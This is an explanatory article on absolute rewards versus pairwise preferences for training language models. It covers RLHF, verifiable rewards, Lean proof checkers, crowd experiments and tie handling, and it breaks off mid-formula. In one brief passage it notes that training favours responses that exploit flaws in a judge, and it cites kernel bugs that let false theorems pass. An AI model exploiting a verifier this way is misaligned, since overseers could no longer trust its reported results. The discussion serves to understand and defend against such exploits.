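# Absolute rewards and pairwise preferences as training feedback, and why a proof checker favours absolute rewards

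## Two ways to grade a model's responses

Absolute rewards and pairwise preferences are two kinds of feedback that developers use to train AI systems, especially large language models, after initial training on text. An absolute reward is a number that a judge gives one response without comparing it with others. A pairwise preference is a judgement about which of two responses to the same task is better. For example, a teacher marking an arithmetic test gives absolute rewards, while a juror choosing the better of two poems gives a pairwise preference.

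Converting either kind of feedback into the other can lose information, and how much depends on the judge. A formal proof checker is an especially clear test case because it returns a definite answer for each response but does not rank two correct ones.

### The setting

A prompt x gives a language model a task, such as answering a question, writing a poem or proving a theorem. The model generates its response piece by piece, sampling each piece from probabilities it computes, so the same prompt can produce different responses. Researchers therefore treat the model as a policy π, a probability distribution over responses, and write π(y | x) for the probability of response y to prompt x. Running the model k times on the same prompt gives a slate of k responses, y₁ to yₖ.

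A judge, which may be a person, another model or an ordinary program, then grades the responses. The last part of the setting is the learner, the procedure that uses the grades. Often the learner changes the policy by adjusting the model's parameters so that responses with good grades become more probable. It can also leave the policy unchanged and select among the responses. In best-of-N sampling, for example, the model produces N responses and the user receives the one with the highest score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of the field by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), covers this method.

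When only correctness matters, a single number, the pass rate p, describes how well the policy does on a prompt. It is the probability that one sampled response is correct. A policy with a pass rate of 0.25 on a theorem proves it, on average, once in four attempts.

### Labels and verdicts

Suppose the learner has a slate of k responses, y₁ to yₖ, to a prompt x. Under absolute feedback, it receives a label r(x, yᵢ) for each response yᵢ. A label can be any number, such as a mark out of ten, but a label for correctness is usually 1 (correct) or 0 (incorrect). Each label depends only on the prompt and its own response, so removing y₂ from the slate doesn't change y₁'s label. Under pairwise feedback, the learner receives two responses and one verdict, that the first is better, that the second is better or, if the judge has that option, that neither is.

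Lambert illustrates both methods in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*. In one exercise, an annotator (a person who grades model output) gives 4 out of 5 to a sentence about Paris being the capital of France. In another, the annotator prefers a fuller answer about Paris to the bare word "Paris". Unlike the score, which has meaning by itself, the preference doesn't show whether the better answer is excellent or merely less bad.

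These definitions differ both in how many responses the judge sees and in what form the label takes, and the two can vary separately. A thumbs-up button collects an absolute label on a single response. An image generator that shows several pictures and asks the user to pick one collects a comparison among more than two. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) defines preference feedback for a slate of any size K, with pairwise feedback as the case K = 2. Absolute labels can also be collected on a large slate. In *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) base their theory on such training data, where every prompt comes with k independent responses from one policy and a list of the acceptable ones.

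Hanneke and colleagues note that developers usually collect only two responses per prompt for people to compare. Tests of absolute rewards against pairwise preferences therefore often compare many labels with a single preference, and absolute rewards may appear better only because they cover more responses. A fair test uses the same k responses for both methods, comparing k labels with the preferences for all k(k − 1)/2 pairs, which is six pairs when k is four.

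### Learning from people's preferences and from automatic checks

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives rewards and learns to favour the actions that earned higher rewards. A language model's action is its response. Developers get the reward from two main sources.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually relies on comparisons between responses. Liu and colleagues describe the standard pipeline in three stages. Developers first train the model to imitate good responses that people wrote. Next, they show annotators pairs of responses to the same prompt, record which one each annotator prefers, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict scores that agree with those choices. Finally, they train the first model, now called the policy, to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty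 for drifting too far from where it was at the start of this stage.

The survey takes its running example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the output of 21 language models. A user asks who the South African president is. One model replies "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change and recommends checking the latest sources. The user prefers the second reply. The dataset records the prompt, the two replies and which one the user preferred, but not whether either answer is correct.

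People supply comparisons, and the reward model converts them into the scores that the policy trains on. It normally relies on the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that one response is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their hidden scores. RLHF usually uses comparisons but doesn't require them. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) includes a method, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, that needs only "good" or "bad" labels on individual responses.

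Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, or RLVR, replaces the reward model with a verifier, a procedure that decides whether a single response is correct. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes the policy as earning a reward only when its response is verifiably correct. The feedback is absolute from the start, usually a 1 or a 0. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the domains where this works: mathematics, code that must pass a set of tests, formal logic, factual questions with an answer in a database, and games that end in a win or a loss.

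*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this stage of training, points out that a program of this sort gives a response the same score every time, almost instantly and at nearly no cost, with no second model to run. Liu and colleagues explain that with human preferences, the statistical problem is to estimate a hidden score from noisy judgements. A verifier gives a much cleaner signal, but correct responses may be so rare that the hard part is finding any. Most requests for help or advice have no verifier at all.

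Rewards called "verifiable" come from checks that vary widely in quality. A program can pass every test its developers wrote and still fail on an input nobody thought of. Some verifiers are language models, such as those that decide whether two mathematical expressions are equivalent. A proof checker is among the strictest verifiers.

### What a proof checker takes in and returns

A proof checker is a program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows by the rules of the logic. Lean is a prominent example, a programming language in which people write both mathematical statements and their proofs. Lean's own tutorial, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, includes a proof that if A and B both hold, then B and A both hold. With the letters adapted, it takes one line:

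`example (h : A ∧ B) : B ∧ A := And.intro (And.right h) (And.left h)`

The part before `:=` is the statement. The symbol ∧ means "and", h names the assumption that A ∧ B holds, and B ∧ A is the conclusion. The part after `:=` is the proof. `And.right h` extracts a proof of B from the assumption, `And.left h` extracts a proof of A, and `And.intro` joins the two, in that order, into a proof of B ∧ A. In Lean every expression has a type, and the type of a proof is the proposition it proves. To check the proof, Lean works out the type of the expression and compares it with the stated conclusion. Here they match, so Lean accepts the proof.

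A proof checker takes a statement, a candidate proof, and the definitions and axioms the proof may use, and either accepts the proof or returns an error. For training, the statement is part of the prompt x and the proof is the response y. The reward r(x, y) is 1 if the checker accepts the proof and 0 if it doesn't. The model must not be able to change the statement, since it could then prove something easier instead.

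A good verifier is both sound and complete. It is sound if it accepts only correct responses, so that a 1 guarantees correctness. Software tests that let a faulty program through are unsound. A verifier is complete if it accepts every correct response, so that a 0 guarantees a fault. An answer key that lists "1/2" and rejects "0.5" is incomplete. For a proof checker, "correct" means that y is a valid formal proof of the statement in x, and the checker is designed to be both sound and complete. It can still fail to accept a valid proof if checking the proof exceeds a time limit.

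A 0 from a proof checker means only that the attempt is not a proof. The theorem may still be true, and an attempt with one small gap gets the same 0 as gibberish.

A proof checker is a strong judge in the sense that its verdict on any response deserves trust, whoever wrote the response. In Lean, the kernel gives this verdict. *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes the kernel as a program with the minimum machinery needed to construct expressions in Lean's logic and check them. It would be no use for discovering a hard proof, but a judge can be strong in this sense without mathematical talent. Everything outside the kernel can only propose proofs for it to check. *Trace-Tree Magmas* (2026), which reports computer-generated proofs in algebra, states that its search programs may therefore miss a solution or submit a file that the kernel rejects, but they cannot make a false theorem pass. *AI with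 Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) likewise bases its trust on the kernel and the statement being proved, not on the model that produced the proof or how fluently the model explains it.

It is hard for a judge to grade responses correctly whoever wrote them, and training makes this matter. As the policy changes, it produces responses unlike any the judge has graded before, and if exploiting a flaw in the judge earns reward, training will favour the responses that do so. Lean's reference manual is similarly cautious and classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones. For high-risk cases, it recommends a tool that builds the proof in an isolated environment, runs it through the kernel again and confirms that the theorem proved is the one originally set.

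Actual kernels fall a little short of the ideal. *Lean4Lean* (2024) records no soundness bugs in Lean 3's kernel over its entire release history, but some in Lean 4's. In July 2026, a release note from Lean (2026) announced a fix for a bug that let a malicious program get any statement accepted, even a false one. A kernel also cannot check whether the formal statement captures what its human author meant. With those two reservations, full trust in the verdict is a reasonable idealisation for a proof checker, though it would be a poor one for most other judges.

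### Four candidate proofs

Let a model attempt the little theorem above four times, and let the slate come out as follows.

| Response | Candidate proof | What it proves | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | `And.intro (And.right h) (And.left h)` | B ∧ A | 1 |
| y₂ | `And.intro (And.left h) (And.right h)` | A ∧ B | 0 |
| y₃ | `And.right h` | B | 0 |
| y₄ | `h` | A ∧ B | 0 |

Response y₂ joins the two halves in their original order, y₃ gives only one half, and y₄ returns the assumption. Absolute feedback on the four responses is the list (1, 0, 0, 0).

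Pairwise feedback instead compares the four responses two at a time, which gives six pairs. Three pairs compare y₁ with y₂, y₃ or y₄. These are mixed pairs, meaning that exactly one of the two responses is correct, and y₁ wins all three. The other three pairs compare y₂, y₃ and y₄ with one another. These are ties, meaning that both responses have the same reward, in this case 0. A learner that sees all six results can work out the original labels, because if the only possible labels are 1 and 0, a response that wins must be a 1 and one that loses must be a 0. A learner that sees only one pair, drawn at random, has a 50% chance of getting a tie.

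Suppose instead that all four attempts fail, say because the model replaces y₁ with `And.left h`, which proves only A. The labels are (0, 0, 0, 0), and all six pairs are ties. The pairs are also all ties if every attempt succeeds, giving labels (1, 1, 1, 1), which is easy to arrange because Lean accepts several notations for the same proof. Lean's logic can't break these ties between correct proofs, because the kernel treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal.

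The two sets of comparisons are identical, so a learner that sees only these comparisons cannot tell whether all four proofs failed or all four succeeded. Of the sixteen ways to label four proofs with 1s and 0s, only these two produce the same full set of comparisons. A system that has to deliver a proof can deliver any of the four if they all succeeded, but should deliver none if they all failed, in which case a developer might draw more samples or switch to an easier theorem.

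The problem is worse if the judge cannot declare a tie. Lambert mentions an eight-point comparison scale from the early training of Anthropic's Claude models that has no neutral midpoint, so annotators must favour one response. Given the four failed proofs, a judge using that scale would have to prefer one wrong proof to another in every pair.

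## What people capture when they score and when they compare

For the four candidate proofs, the labels determine the result of every comparison, because a comparison only combines the proof checker's verdicts on the two proofs. But a person who scores two essays on Monday and compares them on Tuesday makes a new judgement, which may reverse the order of the scores. When people do the grading, what the developer learns therefore depends on whether they are asked for scores or comparisons. Researchers often call scores cardinal feedback, because they express amounts, and comparisons ordinal feedback, because they express only an order.

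### Why raters find scores hard

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues for comparisons in *Optimizing with comparisons*, a post from his AI control blog carried on the website Arbital. He finds it hard to imagine rating an AI system's action a with a number V(a) between 0 and 1, because his judgement would depend on what the system is capable of and what else it could have done. A summary of a contract might deserve 0.9 if no system could do better, but 0.4 if this one could easily have found the clause that matters. A comparison C(a, a′), positive when a is better and negative when a′ is, removes much of the difficulty because a′ serves as the reference point.

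A rater could try to spread scores over the whole scale so that any two importantly different actions get clearly different numbers. Christiano objects that the scores would have to be both sensitive and consistent. If they aren't sensitive enough, a slightly better response earns the same score, and the system has no incentive to make small improvements. Consistency is also hard to maintain, since a rater who gives a response 0.62 this week may give an equally good one 0.58 next month. The two requirements conflict because finer distinctions can be reversed by smaller drifts in scoring.

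Christiano adds that even scores that are right on average contain noise that a direct comparison could avoid. To see how, write the score of response i as

sᵢ = qᵢ + bᵢ + eᵢ

where qᵢ is the response's quality, bᵢ is how generous the rater feels at the time, and eᵢ is a slip in judging that particular response. The difference between two scores is then

s₁ − s₂ = (q₁ − q₂) + (b₁ − b₂) + (e₁ − e₂).

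A rater who looks at both responses together is equally generous to both, so b₁ − b₂ is zero. Suppose the better response leads by 0.05, the rater's generosity varies from one occasion to the next following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, and there are no slips. Separate scores then put the worse response first about 36% of the time, while a direct comparison always gets the order right.

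This advantage depends on the source of the noise. A rater who scores both responses side by side in one sitting is also equally generous to both, and a proof checker's scores don't vary with mood. Christiano accepts that an evaluator with unlimited time could do without comparisons by working out everything the system might have done instead, but he doubts that any real evaluator could do this. He expects comparisons to help most early in training, when nearly every output is bad, because a rater who would give almost all of them the lowest mark can still pick the less bad of two. Comparisons can also form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Christiano's answer to that problem belongs with the methods for turning comparisons into scores.

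In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used people's comparisons to train AI systems. People watched two clips, each one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and chose the better one, called them equal or declined to compare them. Answers took three to five seconds on average. The researchers trained a simulated robot to do backflips with 900 answers, collected in less than an hour. They say they chose comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, especially on the robot tasks.

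Christiano and colleagues also ran a test without people, in which a program that knew the true reward supplied either the total reward of each clip or a comparison between clips. On the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better. They suggest that this was because the rewards varied so much in size that the learner struggled to predict exact totals. On the Atari games, where they had reduced the rewards to little more than a plus or minus sign, neither format was consistently better. Some of the benefit on the robot tasks therefore came from the difficulty of fitting a model to numbers on very different scales, rather than from human inconsistency. Preparing the numbers better might also have reduced that difficulty.

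### Seven tasks for crowd workers

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, measured how accurately people score and compare. They ran seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, with 100 workers for each task. They randomly assigned each worker to either score or compare. In the age task, for instance, a worker either estimated the age of each person in a set of photographs or picked the older person in each pair.

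To measure both versions the same way, Shah and colleagues turned the scores into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was larger. They counted how often workers got the order wrong in each version, counting a tie between two scores as half an error. Two of the tasks, rating advertising taglines and rating the relevance of images to a search, had no correct answers, so the error rate for those tasks is how often workers disagreed with one another.

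| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring | Time to compare | Time to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating taglines for a product | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Judging the areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Counting spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Guessing ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Estimating distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
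| Identifying the pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Rating the relevance of images | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

The workers made fewer errors comparing than scoring on all seven tasks, although the gap was only two percentage points for taglines. The gap was largest for distances, where the workers' estimates in miles put two distances in the right order barely more often than chance.

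The times are harder to compare because they are medians for a whole task, and the comparing version grouped the same questions into pairs. If each question appeared in only one pair, workers who compared gave half as many answers as workers who scored. In that case, comparing was much faster per answer for spelling and distances, but about as fast or slower for the rest.

### Why a score can carry more bits and less information

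In theory, a score should be more informative than a comparison. A whole number from 0 to 100 can take 101 values and so carry up to log₂ 101, or about 6.7, bits of information, while a choice between two items carries at most one bit. Anyone who has the scores can also sort them to work out every comparison. By the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, processing data can't add information about what they measure, so it seems that comparisons can never be more informative than scores.

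Shah and colleagues answer that the theorem applies only to comparisons computed from the scores. Workers who compare two items directly don't first score each item and then subtract. Someone may know that Boston is closer to New York than to Chicago without knowing either distance, and asking for the distances would not capture that knowledge. Scores and direct comparisons are separate measurements, so the theorem doesn't rank them.

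The figure of 6.7 bits is also a ceiling. A rater reaches it only if all 101 values are equally likely and every answer is exactly right. For a more realistic figure, suppose that either item in a pair is equally likely to be the larger one and that errors are equally likely in both directions. An answer with error rate ε then provides

1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂ (1 − ε)

bits about which item is larger. For the circles, a direct comparison with a 6% error rate provides 0.67 bits, while the order of two scores, with an 18% error rate, provides 0.32. For the distances, the figures are 0.34 bits for a comparison and 0.005 for the order of two scores. This calculation leaves out anything the scores reveal about the size of the difference, which is where scores have their advantage.

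### When comparing gives the better estimate

Developers normally combine many answers into an estimate of each item's quality. Shah and colleagues therefore asked when n comparisons among d items give a better estimate than n scores. In their model of scoring, an answer about item j is

y = wⱼ + ε

where wⱼ is the item's true quality and ε is random noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ_c. In their model of comparing, called the Thurstone model, an answer about items j and k is

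y = sign(wⱼ − wₖ + ε)

so the worker reports only whether a noisy difference is positive or negative. The noise here has its own standard deviation, σ_o. The Thurstone model closely resembles the Bradley-Terry model and differs in the shape of its noise.

They measured success by the minimax risk, the expected squared error of the best possible estimation method under the true qualities that suit it least. With enough answers spread evenly over the items, the risk per item from scores is exactly dσ_c²/n. For comparisons they proved only that the risk lies between two limits:

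0.0008κ · dσ_o²/n ≤ risk per item ≤ (5/κ²) · dσ_o²/n

Here κ = Φ(2B/σ_o)(1 − Φ(2B/σ_o)), B is the largest absolute value an item's quality can take, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

The factor d/n appears in every expression, so it cancels in a comparison of the two formats. Comparing is certain to be better when 5σ_o²/κ² is less than σ_c², and scoring is certain to be better when σ_c² is less than 0.0008κσ_o². Since κ is never more than a quarter, comparing is guaranteed to be better only if scores are at least nine times as noisy as comparisons. The theorem doesn't determine which format is better in the wide range between the two conditions. In practice, it shows that the choice depends on the noise in each answer, and hardly at all on how many items or answers there are. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues,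 2015) proved that this also holds for a broader class of models that includes Bradley-Terry.

Reducing the noise in the comparisons, σ_o, does not always help. As σ_o approaches zero, κ shrinks so fast that the upper bound on the error goes to infinity. If the better item wins every time, however small its lead, the results give the correct order but no longer show how large any lead is.

For three of their tasks, Shah and colleagues then estimated the true answers 100 times, each time from five randomly chosen workers. For distances, the average squared error was 0.168 from comparisons and 0.330 from scores. For spelling mistakes, where the two formats had been about equally noisy, scores were slightly better, at 0.350 against 0.358. For piano notes, comparisons gave 0.444 and scores 0.508, but with standard deviations of about 0.3 across repetitions, this gap means little. Comparisons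 recovered the order of the items better in all three tasks. Shah and colleagues recommend collecting a few answers of each kind to questions with known answers and measuring the noise before choosing a format.

### Scores from raters with different scales

Different people also use different scales, so one reviewer's 7 may be another's 4. Critics of ratings often conclude that only each person's ranking is worth keeping. In *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, Wang and Shah (2018) examine an extreme case in which two reviewers each score one of two papers, assigned at random, and their scales may be distorted in any way. Neither reviewer has seen both papers, so there are no rankings to keep. Wang and Shah ask whether the two scores can still be used to pick the better paper more reliably than guessing.

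Scores from two reviewers who each read a different paper can still help identify the better paper, provided each reviewer would score the better paper higher. Suppose a strict reviewer would give the better paper 3 out of 10 and the worse one 2, while a generous reviewer would give them 9 and 7, and the papers are assigned at random. If the strict reviewer gets the better paper, the worse paper leads by 7 to 3. If the generous reviewer gets it, the better paper leads by 9 to 2. Always choosing the paper with the higher score is therefore right half the time, which is no better than guessing. Choosing it with probability ½ + gap/20, where the gap is the difference between the scores, is right 30% of the time in the first case and 85% in the second, for an average of 57.5%.

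The method works for any such pair of reviewers. The better paper's leads under the two assignments, −4 and 7 in the example, add up to the same total as the extra points each reviewer would give the better paper, (3 − 2) + (9 − 7). That total is always positive, so if the better paper trails under one assignment, it leads by more under the other. The advantage may be tiny, and one reviewer who read both papers would usually do far better. Different scales therefore make scores from different people less useful, but not worthless.

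### What comparisons leave out across prompts

Christiano's argument and the crowd experiments concern items that a person could sensibly compare. Training a language model also involves choosing between improvements on different prompts. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that comparisons of responses lack the information needed to make these choices.

In their example, model A corrects a dangerous error in an answer to a medical question, and model B has slightly better spelling or style on two other prompts. Suppose the medical correction is worth 100 units to the developer and each of B's improvements is worth 0.2. Counting wins favours B by two to one, but adding up the values favours A by 100 − (0.2 + 0.2) = 99.6. If A had only corrected a misspelt drug name, worth 0.3, B would be the better choice by 0.1. The three comparisons would be the same in both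 cases, so the developer couldn't use them to work out which model is better.

Whitfill and Slocum generalise the example in a theorem. They assume that the developer has consistent preferences over whole models, and that training must choose from a limited set of feasible models. They prove that no algorithm that receives only comparisons between responses to the same prompt can always choose the best feasible model. The proof uses two models, each better on one of two prompts, and two developers who agree about which response to each prompt is better but disagree about which prompt matters more. However many of these comparisons the developers make, they supply identical data, so the algorithm must choose the same model for both, which is the wrong model for one of them.

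The theorem matters only if training involves such trade-offs. If one feasible model were best on every prompt, comparisons could identify it. To check, Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 held-out examples through a run of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Overall performance improved, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss (the error that training tries to reduce) than they started with. The run was trading performance on some prompts for performance on others, without data showing which prompts mattered more.

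The Bradley-Terry model estimates how much better one response is than another from how often people prefer it. Whitfill and Slocum object that this frequency measures how obvious an improvement is, which may have little to do with its importance. Almost everyone would prefer a response without a glaring spelling mistake to one with it, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice, so the model would assign both improvements about the same value. Most datasets also contain only one judgement of each pair, so they can't show how often people prefer one response to the other.

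Whitfill and Slocum's result supports measuring the size of each improvement. They also prove that adding a constant to every reward on a prompt doesn't change which model is best, even if the constant differs between prompts. Comparisons would therefore be enough if they recorded how much better one response is than the other, in units that mean the same on every prompt. The developer doesn't have to know how good either response is by itself.

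### Putting a price on the better response

Whitfill and Slocum collect such comparisons by asking annotators how much they would pay to replace one response with the other, a technique economists call willingness to pay. They argue that a five-point scale wouldn't work because a 5 isn't worth five times as much as a 1, whereas five dollars is worth five times as much as one dollar. This argument depends on their assumption that each extra dollar is worth the same to the annotator. The prices are hypothetical because no money changes hands.

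Five annotators priced the difference between the two responses in each of more than 25,000 pairs. In one pair, one response was a full answer about data structures and the other was only the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". The dataset records a value of 6.34 for the improvement. In another pair, both responses correctly explained the phrase "nuclear family", one a little more formally, and the value was 0.13.

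People usually object that scores take more effort and that annotators use different scales. Annotators reported that adding a price took roughly 6–10% longer than choosing a winner. To make the scales comparable, Whitfill and Slocum divided each annotator's prices by their standard deviation, so that someone who names large sums for everything doesn't dominate. This works only if annotators differ by a constant factor. It wouldn't correct for one annotator caring more about style and another more about facts.

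To train on the prices, they replace the usual preference objective with a squared error,

(r(x, y′) − r(x, y) − w)²

where w is the price of moving from response y to response y′. They call the matching version of DPO cardinal DPO. On held-out pairs, its error in predicting the prices was 56% lower than that of ordinary DPO. This shows that the prices contain a pattern a model can learn, but since only cardinal DPO had trained on prices, it had an advantage in predicting them.

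Their first training experiment tests the theorem more directly. Annotators gave both preferences and prices on three prompts where two models differed, then stated which model they preferred overall. In 401 trials, cardinal DPO favoured the model the annotator preferred 90% of the time, compared with 83% for ordinary DPO. In the 48 trials where the methods disagreed, the figures were 92% and 33%. (These last two add up to more than 100% because either choice counted as right when an annotator liked both models equally.) Comparisons alone were therefore enough to pick the right model in most trials, though the theorem shows that they can't be enough in every case.

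The second experiment replaced people with a reward model whose scores served as the truth. Cardinal DPO received the exact difference between two scores, while ordinary DPO received only the winner. Cardinal DPO achieved a 50% higher average reward, and after 2,000 training steps it had already surpassed what ordinary DPO reached after more than 14,000. But these differences contained no human error, which was the main problem with scores in the crowd experiments, so the result shows how useful score differences could be if people reported them perfectly.

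The third experiment used prices from people and realistic training, and the gains were smaller. Cardinal DPO produced the preferred response 51.6% of the time, and ordinary DPO 51.1%. When Whitfill and Slocum gave more weight to pairs with higher prices, cardinal DPO led by 56.7% to 52.8%. It did worse on pairs that differed only in style, by 55.6% to 66.7%, as expected of a method that prioritises large improvements. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares models with GPT-4, its win rate was 5.9%, against 3.8% for ordinary DPO. All these differences are in the direction the theorem suggests, but they are modest, and the price-weighted measure favours the method trained on prices.

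### Scores and preferences for the same responses

Annotators can also report the strength of a preference without naming a price. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes datasets in which annotators choose between labels such as "slightly better" and "significantly better". A developer can then train the reward model to put a wider gap between the rewards for two responses when the preference is stronger. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) gives a statistical method for learning how large a reward gap each label represents. Such labels solve the problem of trade-offs only if "significantly better" means about the same amount on every prompt, but annotators might give that label both to a correction of a fatal dose and to a thorough rewrite of a dull poem.

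In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) compared scores and graded preferences on the same prompts and responses. They note that earlier comparisons had used different prompts and responses for each format, so it was impossible to tell whether the format or the material caused a difference. Their annotators saw a prompt and two responses, rated each response on five-point scales for helpfulness and other qualities, and then said whether one was slightly better, better or much better than the other. They couldn't call the responses equally good, but they could reject both as invalid.

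The scores and preferences largely agreed, with a correlation of 0.90 between the strength of a preference and the difference in helpfulness scores. But when two responses had the same helpfulness score, annotators showed a consistent preference for one of them in 45.5% of cases. The five-point scale was too coarse to record differences that annotators could see, which supports Christiano's point about sensitivity.

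It is harder to judge whether preferences are more reliable than scores. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement between annotators, the preferences in the final dataset reached 0.878, compared with 0.791 for the helpfulness scores. But agreement on the raw preferences was only 0.489, and it rose after Wang and colleagues filtered the data. They kept the three most similar judgements for each pair and removed the 10% of pairs with the widest disagreement. They also dropped another 22% whose average preference was close to zero, and leaving out close calls makes any set of comparisons look more reliable.

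Wang and colleagues then trained reward models on each kind of feedback and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model must give the better of two responses the higher score.

| Training data and method | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness scores | 93.0 |
| Preferences, without their strength | 91.5 |
| Preferences, weighted by their strength | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness scores, then weighted preferences | 93.7 |

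The model trained on scores learned to predict the helpfulness score. The models trained on preferences used the Bradley-Terry loss, −log σ(r_c − r_r), where r_c and r_r are the rewards of the chosen and rejected responses and σ is the logistic function, which turns the difference into a probability. For the weighted version, Wang and colleagues multiplied this loss by 1, 2 or 3 according to how strong the preference was. This closed most of the gap between preferences and scores, and the remaining 0.3 points are too small a difference to favour either format. They conclude that the format matters little as long as training uses everything the annotators recorded. Training on scores and then on weighted preferences did better than either alone, and further adjusting the model's parameters raised the result to 94.1.

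Two features of the test limit what it shows about scores. Annotators rated each response with the other in view, so they had a reference point, whereas Christiano worries about raters who have none. RewardBench also tests only whether a model puts two responses in the right order, not how accurately it scores each one. Wang and colleagues point out that a developer can use absolute scores to discard every response below a chosen level, because the model trained on scores usually gives numbers between 0 and 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful. The best model trained on preferences gave rewards from about −33.5 to 2.7, which could be interpreted only by comparison with the rewards of other responses to the same prompt.

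### Combining ratings and comparisons on a budget

In *The Benefits of Diversity*, Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) asked how to divide a fixed budget between ratings and comparisons. They assume that a comparison takes more effort than a rating because the person must keep two items in mind. The crowd workers' times seem to contradict this, but those workers judged items such as circles and photographs, which take only moments to look at. With long texts or videos, most of the effort goes into reading or watching, and a comparison requires a person to read or watch two items. Two ratings require this too, however, and Fageot and colleagues note that comparing an item with one the person already knows may add little work.

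One statistical model treats a rating as a comparison between the item and an imaginary item of neutral quality, so it can estimate the same hidden scores from both ratings and comparisons. In simulations with 100 items, randomly chosen pairs and equal costs for ratings and comparisons, the split of the budget between the two made little difference, though comparisons alone did slightly better.

Combining ratings and comparisons helped under more specific conditions. Fageot and colleagues gave errors about the best items much more weight, as a recommendation system might, and let a few items be far better than the rest. They counted each comparison as three or eight ratings against the budget. They collected the ratings first and used them to concentrate the comparisons on items that seemed good. The ratings quickly separated good items from bad ones, and the comparisons then distinguished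 among the best. In the simulation with the largest gain, the weighted correlation between estimated and true scores rose from about 0.6 with either format alone to over 0.9 with both. It stayed near 0.9 whether comparisons took 10% of the budget or 90%.

No people took part in these simulations, and that gain required a budget large enough for 1,000 ratings of every item. Fageot and colleagues accept that one user could not realistically give repeated independent ratings of the same item. Wang and colleagues obtained a much smaller gain, 0.7 points over scores alone, by training on scores and then on preferences, but their data came from real annotators.

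## Turning absolute rewards into comparisons

Anyone who has absolute rewards can work out comparisons from them without asking the judge anything more. For two responses y and y′ to the same prompt x, the rule is to

prefer y to y′ when r(x, y) > r(x, y′)

and to call the pair a tie when the two rewards are equal. The rule keeps the order of the responses and discards the size of the differences. Marks of 9 and 2 out of ten give the same comparison as marks of 6 and 5. Labels of 1 and 0 have no such sizes to lose, because two different labels always differ by 1. With a proof checker, everything the conversion loses is in the ties.

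A slate with g correct and b incorrect responses gives g × b mixed pairs, so the four candidate proofs, with labels (1, 0, 0, 0), give three. If the policy's pass rate is p, a random pair is mixed with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half. This probability is 37.5% at a pass rate of 0.25 but only about 2% at 0.01 or 0.99, so nearly all pairs are ties on very hard and very easy theorems.

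### Three ways to treat a tie

A developer can drop the ties, toss a coin to pick a winner, or report them as a third result.

| Treatment | Labels (1, 0, 0, 0) | Labels (0, 0, 0, 0) or (1, 1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Drop ties | 3 wins for y₁ | No data |
| Toss a coin | 3 wins for y₁ and 3 random results | 6 random results |
| Report ties | 3 wins for y₁ and 3 ties | 6 ties |

Dropping ties does no further harm to a mixed slate if the learner trains on all its mixed pairs together, because every response then appears at least once as a winner or a loser. But a slate whose responses all succeeded or all failed disappears from the data. A learner that trains only on scattered pairs also gets no information that two responses were equally good. Dropping ties is still common. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) note in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* that the developers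 of the Llama 3 models discarded pairs of similar responses before training with DPO.

Breaking ties with a coin toss creates preferences where none exist. If all four proofs in a slate fail, coin tosses decide all six pairs, and half the time one proof wins all three of its comparisons. The results then look the same as if that proof were the only correct one. Over many pairs, these false preferences cancel out, and a Bradley-Terry model learns roughly equal rewards for tied responses. A developer can get the same average effect with less noise by training the model to give each response in a tie a 50% chance of winning.

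*RENEW* (2026) compares this 50% label with dropping ties. The experiments train models to predict how simulated environments will change, using 10,000 comparisons between candidate predictions. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, including ties reduced the error of a simple baseline from 0.115 to 0.086, but raised the error of the paper's own method from 0.078 to 0.085. Most differences were within the margin of error, and neither way of handling ties was consistently better.

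Chen and colleagues found a clearer effect from naming a winner in close pairs. They sampled 32 translations of each sentence and scored them automatically. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a near-tie, with the higher-scoring one as the winner. Adding the near-ties to the clear pairs made DPO's translations worse and kept the policy closer to its starting point. Chen and colleagues would expect the policy to move less, because when either translation in a pair could win, the ideal policy leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged.

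To report ties, they used a model that Rao and Kupper published in 1967. If d is the reward of y minus the reward of y′, then

P(y wins) = σ(d − α) and P(y′ wins) = σ(−d − α)

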